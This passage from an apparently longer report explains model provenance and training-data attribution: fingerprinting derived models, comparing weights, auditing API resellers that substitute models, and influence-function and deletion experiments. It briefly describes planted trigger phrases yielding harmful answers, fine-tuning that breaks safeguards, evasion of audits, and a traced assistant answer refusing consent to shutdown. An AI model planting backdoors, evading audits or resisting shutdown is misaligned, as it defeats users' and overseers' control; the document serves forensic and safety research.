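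Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the possible parent 40% of the time and with the closest control 30% of the time. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the gap is nearly five standard errors. The program reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with any control, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

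The test used two collections from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One contained general-purpose models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the other contained smaller, more varied models. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of descendants for which the program found the parent.

| Prompts per model | General-purpose models: precision | Recall | Varied smaller models: precision | Recall |
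|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, even though more data normally makes a statistical test more reliable. The test measures similarity, so with enough prompts it also detects the slight resemblance between models that merely learned from similar data. A tiny *p*-value therefore shows that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls, but doesn't establish that the suspect was derived from the candidate.

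The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the general-purpose models and below 10% for the varied ones. If the suspect is a coding model and none of the controls are, any other coding model will look like its parent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) objects that the method gives no exact *p*-value for independently trained models, and reports an experiment on the Pythia family of models in which it fails. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure such errors only by experiment.

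### Comparing the weights

With both sets of weights, an investigator could simply subtract one from the other, but a copier can defeat that. Reordering a model's internal dimensions, or rotating certain matrices, changes almost every weight without changing the output. AWM, a method by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), allows for such disguises:

1. It takes the tables that turn words into lists of numbers and keeps the words that both models share.
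2. It finds the ordering and signs of the columns that make the two tables most alike, which undoes any reordering.
3. It compares the matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to, layer by layer, using a measure of similarity that rotation and rescaling don't affect.
4. It averages the results into a score, where 100% means identical.

The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 60 pairs that each contained a base model and a known descendant, and on 90 pairs of independently trained models. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, for two versions of OpenLLaMA. A rival method, REEF, gave some unrelated pairs scores above 95%.

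Even with perfect separation of all 150 pairs, the true false-match rate could be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence if the 90 unrelated pairs were independent. They aren't independent, because they come from only 20 models, ten of each size, and each model is paired with all nine others of its size. Using each model once would leave ten pairs, and ten correct results are compatible with a false-match rate of up to 26%. Similarly, 60 correct results on related pairs are compatible with a miss rate of about 5%.

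The scores are more informative than the count. Unrelated models cluster between 0% and 1.5%, while most ordinary fine-tuned models score above 96%. Two independent training runs seem unlikely to produce a score of 97% by chance. One of the 60 descendants scored about 4%, which is much harder to interpret.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, which compares two models by reducing each layer to its singular values. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. GhostSpec first multiplies certain matrices together so that reordering and rescaling cancel out. It then matches the layers of the two models, even if one has more layers, and converts the average difference into a score between 0 and 1.

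GhostSpec achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.987 on 55 model pairs. That figure is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs. Two different matrices can also have the same singular values, because these values leave out the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs. In a separate comparison, Meta's Llama 2 13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 14B had a similarity score of 0.78, although neither is known to descend from the other. An investigator should check such a score by another method before accusing anyone.

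### What survives ordinary changes

Most people who adapt a model are not trying to hide its origin. They fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), merge it with another model, or quantise it (store its weights with less precision to save memory).

Planted answers survive fine-tuning but may become harder to elicit. After Russinovich and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chat model on medical conversations, an owner needed at most 25 queries for a 99% chance of getting two correct answers. A base model that they had taught to follow instructions was the worst case, requiring 270 queries. LLMPrint identified between 87% and 96% of fine-tuned models without using their output probabilities. The models it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, missed variants of Mistral 7B scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests.

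Weight comparison still works after heavier training. Qwen2.5-Coder's developer trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond its base model, and Zeng and colleagues' figures imply an AWM score of about 38%, far above the score of any unrelated pair. The descendant that scored about 4% was a one-billion-parameter model that its developer had cut down from Llama 3 8B.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that tests on fine-tuned models are the easy case and may create false confidence. A fully trained base model has many distinctive features that models fine-tuned from it can inherit, but an investigator may have to compare models that share much less.

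Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, often by some form of averaging. GhostSpec gave a merged descendant of Llama 2 a score of 0.976, the same as for a copy with rescaled weights. But a strong match with one parent doesn't rule out another, and proving that a model went into the mixture doesn't show which parent supplied a harmful ability.

Quantisation to eight bits lowered the probability of Chain & Hash's planted answers by less than 2.5%. LLMPrint had more trouble with quantised models, finding 81% of those based on Qwen3 8B and 83% of those based on Llama 3 8B. This may be because it relies on narrow preferences, which a small rounding error can reverse.

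Distillation copies none of the teacher's weights, and Liu and colleagues list it among the changes that usually defeat weight fingerprints. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's writing, comparing the two models' weights would probably not reveal it.

### Checking what an API serves

Resellers offer access to expensive models at a discount. A dishonest one can save money by substituting a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the output text. Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) checks for this with a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the genuine model and to the reseller's API, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

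To compare them, the auditor needs a function *k* that measures the similarity of two texts, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Let *x* and *x*′ be answers from the genuine model, and *y* and *y*′ answers from the API. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is based on three averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\text{mean}\,k(x,x')+\text{mean}\,k(y,y')-2\,\text{mean}\,k(x,y)$$

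If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a result chance could produce, the auditor pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result. If hardly any random split gives a result as large as the original, the auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same.

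This test doesn't require a list of possible substitutes, unlike a classifier that identifies the source of a text. But it detects any differences in the distribution of answers, including those with innocent causes.

### When one model continues another's conversation

Tian studied a reseller that sends the first four turns of a conversation to the genuine model and the rest to a cheap one. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

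Switching models mid-conversation also makes the substitute harder to recognise, because it picks up the style of the earlier replies. Tian trained a classifier to tell models apart by their text and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine replies. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a whole conversation, the classifier recognised 97% of its replies as not coming from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, detection fell from 87% to 54%. When the genuine model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%.

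To find the cause, Tian had the earlier turns rewritten in the style of a third model. The substitute's replies then moved towards that third model's style, which is good evidence that style causes the effect. Training the classifier on conversations that included a switch between models raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but did not improve detection of a substitute absent from the training data. The effect also matters to an examiner who has only a text, because if a user pasted in pages of Claude's writing and asked another model to continue, the result might look more like Claude's work than that model's usual writing does.

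Auditors can instead ask questions such as "pick a random digit", because different models favour different answers. Such questions exposed every substitute model, even after a switch, but they also wrongly flagged honest services. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. An auditor who collected reference answers only in fresh conversations would flag the genuine Gemma as a substitute in every long session, and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them.

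The equality test failed in the same way. When only the reference answers came from fresh conversations, it rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions for all nine models that Tian tried. When both samples came from fresh conversations, it did so in only 1% to 11%. The statistic was sound, but the auditor was comparing answers given under different conditions. An existing method did better, flagging only 3% of long sessions with the genuine model while catching 97% of substitutes. It uses factual questions at the edge of the genuine model's knowledge and allows for that model's inconsistency.

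### Comparing replies to the same history

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares the reseller's replies with the official model's replies to the same conversation. After each reply under audit, the auditor sends the full history and the user's latest message to the official model four times. A classifier scores all five replies on how closely they resemble the official model's writing, and the auditor records where the reseller's reply ranks.

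If the reseller is honest, its reply is another draw from the same model, so each of the five ranks is equally likely. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier catches fewer substitutes. An honest reply comes last 20% of the time, so coming last once is weak evidence of substitution. An honest reseller's replies come last four times in a row in only one of 625 sessions on average.

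To combine the turns, the auditor converts each rank into a number *u*, which for an honest reseller is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If *r* of the four official replies score lower than the reseller's, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1, then, ignoring ties:

$$u=\frac{r+V}{5},\qquad F=-2\sum_{t=1}^{4}\log u_t$$

The auditor rejects the session if *F* exceeds 15.5, which should happen to an honest reseller 5% of the time. A reply that comes last every time has an average *u* of 0.1, and four values of 0.1 give an *F* of 18.4.

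Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol, with 160 honest sessions and 240 in which a substitute model took over. LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of the honest sessions and detected 81% of the substitutions. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds of substitution by about 14, which is enough to justify another test but not to accuse a reseller.

Repeating the LINEUP test helps because its false alarms come mainly from chance and the auditor draws new references each time. Repetition did little for the detectors that attributed nearly every Kimi K3 text to Claude. Suppose an auditor checks ten sessions and accuses the reseller only if at least four fail. If the sessions are independent, an honest reseller would be falsely accused about once in 640 audits, while one that substitutes another model in every session would almost always be accused. At Tian's cost of $0.45 per Sonnet session,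 the audit would cost $4.50.

The auditor must be able to query the official model at about the same time and with the same settings. When Tian used references that were two to four days old, LINEUP rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions, perhaps because the service had changed in the meantime. The main experiments covered ordinary chat, but resellers' customers mostly use coding agents, which work with long system prompts and run other programs. A reseller that knows the scoring method can also choose its replies to evade detection.

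### From a model's origin to a particular output

Suppose police find a language model on a suspect's laptop, and AWM gives it a score of 99% against Llama 2. The score is strong evidence that the model descends from Llama 2. It doesn't show that the model wrote a particular fraudulent letter, because the comparison doesn't use the letter, and thousands of other people may have such models with equally high scores.

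The examiner can use the weights to calculate the letter's probability under the model on the laptop, but the letter may be almost equally probable under closely related models. A saved prompt or a copy of the letter in the program's history would be better evidence. Similarly, an API audit only shows what the reseller served during the audited sessions. Someone harmed by an answer last month would still need the log of that request.

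## Experiments that remove training data and check the attribution

Researchers can check a training-data attribution by removing the identified documents and retraining the model. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) calls retraining from scratch the "gold-standard" test. Retraining shows what the model would have produced without those documents, whereas asking people whether the documents look relevant would test only resemblance. But it is practical only for small models, or for a short final stage of training (fine-tuning). The evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than those in most lawsuits.

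### Scoring predictions against retrained models

Removing one document from a large training set often changes a model less than a new random seed does. Researchers therefore remove many documents at once and summarise the results in the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom compute it in five steps:

1. They draw many random subsets of the training set, for example by dropping a different 1% of the documents each time.
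2. They train a model on each subset and record its behaviour on a test item, such as its loss on one photograph.
3. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the missing documents to predict that behaviour.
4. They rank the subsets by predicted and by actual behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. They repeat this for other test items and average the correlations.

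Suppose a method ranks five subsets A, B, C, D, E, from lowest loss to highest, but the retrained models come out in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four subsets are each one place off, so the squared differences in rank, *d*², add up to 4. With *n* = 5 subsets, the rank correlation is:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{24}{120} = 0.8$$

An LDS of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. The score depends only on ranks, so a method can score 1 even if it gets the size of every effect wrong by a factor of a thousand. A high LDS is therefore not enough to support expert testimony about how much a dataset contributed.

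MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, does well on both counts. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. When they dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. On Gemma 2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods generally scored below 0.4, and their predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%.

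### How much of a low score is noise

The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions about a single model, whereas the earlier methods predict the average over many training runs.

Random variation between runs can also make a good method look bad. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that it pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

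$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here *R* is the number of times the experimenter retrains on each subset, and λ is the variance from random seeds divided by the variance from the choice of data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, λ was typically 3.43, so even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset, and 0.77 with the usual five. For GPT-2, a small language model, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would reach 0.85 with one retraining. Noise may therefore explain part of the existing methods' low scores on CIFAR-10. It is unlikely to explain the scores near zero on Gemma, unless fine-tuning Gemma is far noisier than fine-tuning GPT-2.

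Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by retraining at least twice on each subset, measuring how much the results differ and subtracting that variance. They needed a fifth to a half as many retrainings to reproduce the usual five-seed score with the same accuracy.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the compute MAGIC needs when there are many outputs to explain. They measure combinations of outputs, with two versions of the method. MAGE is designed to recover the influence scores themselves, so outputs with large scores count most, while SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS and counts every output equally. Each beat the available alternatives at its own task, both on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

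They approximate an output's LDS as the square root of the share of its squared influence scores that the measurements capture. If the measurements capture 64%, the LDS should be about 0.8. The measurements are likely to capture a smaller share for an output unlike all the others, as a disputed output may well be.

### Whether influence functions work on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on a question closer to a real investigation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with 230 harmless examples. Llama then complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% when they trained it on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible.

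The experiment tested whether three influence methods could find those examples. The best of them ranked a harmful example first for only 7% of Llama's harmful answers and 21% of Mistral's. For an answer about insider trading, one method's top choice was an example about recycling paper. A much simpler method compared the model's internal activity on an answer with its activity on each training example. It ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time for both models.

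The influence methods did better on easier tasks. When half the examples were harmful, they ranked a harmful one first 82% to 95% of the time, and they nearly always matched arithmetic problems to training problems of the same type. They also worked fairly well when Li and colleagues planted one secret phrase that triggered harmful answers, but accuracy fell to between 16% and 43% with five phrases.

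Li and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Approximation.** With damping, the approximate inverse Hessian comes close to multiplying every gradient by the same constant, which discards the information about curvature.
- **Convergence.** It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached the minimum that the formula requires, and the methods' accuracy was unstable as training went on.
- **Definition.** Influence functions start from changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Llama's parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, although only the harmful examples broke its safeguards.

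The objection to the definition is the least convincing of the three explanations. An influence function multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the behaviour, so the direction of the change matters as well as its length. MAGIC's results are also hard to reconcile with this objection, because MAGIC computes an influence function exactly and predicted Gemma's retraining results almost perfectly. It neither approximates the Hessian nor assumes convergence, so its success is consistent with the other two explanations. But Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions of losses after random removals, not whether MAGIC could find 20 harmful examples among 250.

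Bayesian influence functions also avoid the Hessian, but have been less successful so far. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. On CIFAR-10, the method matched EK-FAC, within the margin of error, and beat TRAK. It did worse than EK-FAC on Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling nearby models. On the largest Pythia models it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they could not check its accuracy because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute. In later slides, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the method's current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

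*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct success. The researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 documents that their method ranked highest for a given text, then retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model fitted the text worse than models retrained without the documents that three rival methods ranked highest. However, the researchers checked only four texts.

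Different methods can also give different answers about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods based on gradients, on a model's internal states and on surface similarity, and found little agreement in how they ranked the full training data. Two opposing experts could each choose a published method and name different documents. Methods may also perform worse on ordinary web data, since *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant and distracting documents lower performance.

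### Data of the right kind, and data that matters

Comparing internal activity worked well for Li and colleagues because they were looking for examples of a particular kind. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) found that identifying such examples is different from identifying the data that matters most. They trained a model to make predictions from tables, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. They used 5,000 artificial tasks from a generator that recorded how it had made each one, including whether it had left values missing or added misleading shortcuts. They then removed some of the tasks, retrained the model for the same number of steps and tested it on 22 real datasets.

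Performance was measured as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of tasks that an influence function ranked highest lowered this probability by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four attempts, and removing the lowest-ranked 5% raised it by 0.003. The highest-ranked tasks therefore mattered more than most, although four random removals are a small basis for comparison.

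Similarity of internal activity failed this test. When Bouadi and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks it ranked highest, performance fell 0.005 less than after a random removal. When they ranked tasks with the influence function instead, performance fell 0.008 more than after a random removal.

In another comparison, which tried to explain a model's reliance on shortcuts, TracIn was better than the influence function at picking out tasks that contained shortcuts. But among those tasks, removing the ones the influence function chose did more damage than removing the ones TracIn chose. So a newspaper that finds its articles among the documents most like an output has learned what kind of data the model used, but it still has to show that its own articles made a difference.

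### Deleting every source in turn

Dai and Gifford at MIT found a way to exactly delete any one item from an image generator's training data without retraining. They described the design in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) and published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

Their generator is an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different part of the data. At each step of making a picture, the networks predict the noise to remove, and the ensemble averages their predictions. If there are four networks and six artists, for example, each artist's work can go to a different pair of networks, because four networks form exactly six pairs.

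The researchers remove the artist whose work went to networks 1 and 2 by switching those two off. They then generate the picture again from the same starting noise, using networks 3 and 4, which were not trained on that artist's work. Every other artist's work was used to train at least one of these two networks, so no other artist is removed entirely. With 22 networks and each source assigned to 11 of them, the design could handle 705,432 sources.

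Dai and Gifford compared each generated picture with the versions made after deleting each source in turn. They call the largest difference the counterfactual radius. If the radius is tiny, no single source made much difference to the picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example from a model trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, next to the versions produced without each artist's work.

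The main results come from MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The sources they deleted included single images, all the work of one artist, and all the photographs of one person. The radius shrank along an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in data reduced it by about the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this pattern attribution decay.

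They also tested whether the ensemble itself caused the decay. At small scale, they trained 1,282 separate models in the ordinary way and still found it. The decay also persisted in models that take text prompts and under four measures of similarity. It persisted even when they deleted a constant share of the data as the dataset grew, so it does not occur simply because one image is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset.

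Visual similarity was a poor guide to which training images had most affected a generated picture. In the 2024 experiments, Dai and Gifford took a training set of 384 images and retrained a model without each one in turn. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they compared the eight training images that looked most like it with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists had no image in common for 72% of the pictures, compared with 84% expected by chance. With larger training sets, deleting the most similar image had nearly the same effect as deleting any other.

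### What single deletions leave out

According to MIT's account, the picture often "doesn't change" after a deletion. For most of the pictures, this means the change was too small to see. In the 2024 experiments, Dai and Gifford looked for pictures that stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever source they deleted. They used black-and-white handwritten digits, where exact matches are possible, and found 14 such pictures among 3,731. They also estimated that changes would be imperceptible with 100 million training images, but this estimate extrapolates to a dataset about 600 times the size of their largest.

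Deleting sources one at a time can fail to show what they contribute together, as with the two identical documents that each had a leave-one-out effect of zero. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example with four groups of data. A model shows some behaviour if it has trained on group 1 or 2, and also on group 3 or 4. Deleting any one group changes nothing, and neither does deleting groups 1 and 3 together. But deleting groups 1 and 2 ends the behaviour. Each group has a Shapley value of one quarter, so adding up the values would wrongly predict the same effect for both pairs.

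A high LDS does little to rule out this problem, because an experimenter who drops a random 1% of the documents will remove both copies of a duplicated document in only about one subset in 10,000.

Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they had not deleted combinations of sources. Their own experiments show that large groups matter, since deleting all the images of one class as a single source generally made the model produce fewer pictures of that class. They later kept the deleted share constant, which makes the deletions larger but may not put all the similar works in the same deletion. The results support the conclusion that no single artist was necessary for most pictures, but not that the artists' work as a whole was unnecessary.

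Some outputs also have an obvious source. Gizmodo Australia reported that researchers had used certain prompts to make popular image generators reproduce images from their training data. A detailed copy of a photograph is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Dai and Gifford accept that visual comparison can work when a model copies directly. Yet if the dataset contained several copies of the photograph, deleting one at a time would probably fail to identify the source. A trend in the average image is weak evidence about these exceptional ones, which are also the most likely to cause a dispute.

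In most of the ensembles, about half of the networks never saw a given image, so averaging their predictions could dilute a copy that the other half had memorised. A typical commercial generator is a single network that has seen the whole dataset, so it lacks this protection. The 1,282 retrained models address this difference only at small scale. According to MIT, nobody yet knows whether the same decay occurs in large language models.

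Some of the coverage overstated the evidence. Gizmodo called it impossible to draw a causal link between a particular artist's work and a diffusion model's pictures, even if the two look exactly alike. Kaptur, writing for people who license images, replied that the finding is narrower than the claim that models forget where their material came from. The Art Newspaper (2026) set out a possible copyright defence that draws on the study and depends on treating each work separately.

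### Deleting a whole group

To test whether a style or category of images mattered, researchers can remove all of it from the training data and train a new model. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) approximates this without training from scratch. It briefly trains the finished model further to make it "unlearn" one group. This extra training steers the model's responses to that group towards what would be expected from the remaining data, while keeping its other responses as they were.

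They then estimate how probable the disputed picture is under the original model and under the altered one. The exact probability would take too long to compute, so they use a lower bound on its logarithm. They count the group whose removal lowers this bound the most as the main contributor.

To check GUDA, Murata and colleagues also retrained a model without each group in turn, where the groups were the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or 16 artistic styles. The table shows how often each method's main contributor matched the one found by retraining, and the total computing time for 2,048 CIFAR-10 pictures or 320 pictures in the style test.

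| Method | CIFAR-10: agreement | Time | Styles: agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| Similarity to each group's images | 66.2% | Under a minute | 33.8% | Under a minute |
| DAS, which adds up scores for single images | 71.6% | 35 hours | Not tested | – |
| TRAK, which also adds up single scores | 11.8% | 31 hours | Not tested | – |
| Retraining without each group | The standard | 208 hours | The standard | 46 hours |

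On CIFAR-10, the difference in accuracy between GUDA and DAS could be chance, so GUDA's clear advantage is speed. TRAK did hardly better than picking one of the ten classes at random. In the style test, GUDA beat similarity by 12 percentage points, but its first choice still differed from retraining's on more than half the pictures. GUDA is therefore useful for choosing which groups to investigate first, but if royalties had depended on its first choice, most of the payments in this test would have gone to the wrong style.

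The style test is also narrower than its name suggests, because it measures only what the fine-tuning images added. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned a published version of Stable Diffusion on 60 styles, then fine-tuned the same published version again without one style for comparison. Every model had therefore already been trained on any similar art in Stable Diffusion's original web-crawled data. Measuring the effect of a painter's work in that original data would require retraining Stable Diffusion from the start without it.

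To test the claim that filtering would have prevented Grok's sexual deepfakes, xAI could make a copy of Grok's image generator unlearn sexual images and then see what the copy can produce. But Murata and colleagues warn that their unlearning method does not guarantee deletion. If the copy could still make such deepfakes, that would not show that filtering would have been useless, because the copy might have kept some of what it learned from the sexual images.

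## Experiments that match outputs to documents and test whether a work was used

Nobody retrains a large commercial model to settle one dispute, so investigators rely on cheaper evidence. This evidence can support three claims about a document: that it was in the training data (presence), that the output repeats its words (copying), and that the output would have been less likely if the model had not been trained on it (influence).

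### Influence scores for models with billions of parameters

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to four research models at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters, using the EK-FAC approximation. For each answer, the method produced a ranked list of 512-token training passages, each with a score. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by *e*, or about 2.7.

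Most scores were tiny. On the largest model, few passages scored above 0.1, which corresponds to raising the answer's probability by about 10%. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues charted, no passage scored above 1. Influence was also unevenly spread. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer. But 1% of ten million passages is 100,000, so even the top 1% comes from a great many authors. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concludes that a typical answer draws on more than a handful of passages but fewer than millions.

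Larger models drew on passages with less obvious links to the answer. One test traced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but little else. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal talks to a crew about to abandon it, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A search for shared words would probably have missed both. A passage also had hardly any influence unless the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer, so a model can learn little about a fact from a document even if it states the fact plainly.

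These lists can at best suggest which passages to investigate. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, so they may have missed more influential passages. They studied models before fine-tuning, although many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant. They also checked their scores against a mathematical substitute for retraining, rather than against models retrained without the passages.

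### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched all 365 million passages of web text, or 160 billion tokens, used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, corrects it for the curvature of the loss and scales every gradient to the same length. Without the scaling, long irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. A user supplies a prompt and an answer, and TrackStar returns the passages whose gradients are closest in direction to the answer's.

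Chang and colleagues compared it with BM25, a decades-old text search formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They used 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in, and scored the results in two ways.

The first score measures how high a method ranks passages that state the fact. If the first such passage is in position *r*, the method gets 1/*r*, and the average over all prompts is the mean reciprocal rank. BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of prompts, and TrackStar did for 51.5%.

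The other score measures how the passages affect the model. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar picked.

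Some of the passages TrackStar ranked highest could plausibly influence the model's answer indirectly. For the prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage described a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. It doesn't mention Shumye, but it may strengthen the model's association between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. Other top passages look like errors. For the prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films.

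The second score somewhat favours TrackStar, because a small training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to the product of two gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a similar quantity. The score also measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage again. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training may have almost no effect by the end, although the model might never have learned the fact without it.

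Accuracy also depends on the size of the search. TRAK, the older gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking the right sentences from among 300 distractors, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. An expert witness who has tested a method only on a few hundred documents therefore can't say how it will perform on a web-sized training set.

### Exact matches in an open model's data

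The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can look up whether a phrase is in it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for every answer. For one of the models it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
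2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judged by how common their words are. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the whole conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It is fast because it uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase as in a dictionary. The user sees the answer with the matching words highlighted and, beside it, the documents that contain them, each with an excerpt and often a link to the original web page.

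OLMoTrace searches the actual training data, so the documents it displays were in that data. It also shows which words match. It does not show whether a document influenced the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the answer or as support for it. One of their examples is the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, which appears on many pages. The model would very likely have learned it without any one of them.

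Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short fragments that many files share. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's.

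### When text search is enough

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared gradient methods with simpler ones on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding harmful examples, and tracing facts to their sources. They suspected that text search had done well at tracing facts in earlier tests because the sources shared names with the questions. So they changed names in the source documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, to remove this overlap.

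The table sets their results beside those from TrackStar. For each test it gives the score of BM25 and of the best gradient method.

| Test | Measure | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find passages that state a fact (Chang and colleagues) | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Find passages that affect the model (Chang and colleagues) | Rise in the answer's probability | 0.83% | 2.11% |
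| Trace facts with changed names, 8-billion-parameter model (Jiao and colleagues) | Share of sources in the top 50 | 31% | 63% |
| Choose data for pretraining (Jiao and colleagues) | Average accuracy after training | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Choose data for fine-tuning in mathematics (Jiao and colleagues) | Accuracy after training | 60.2% | 59.5% |

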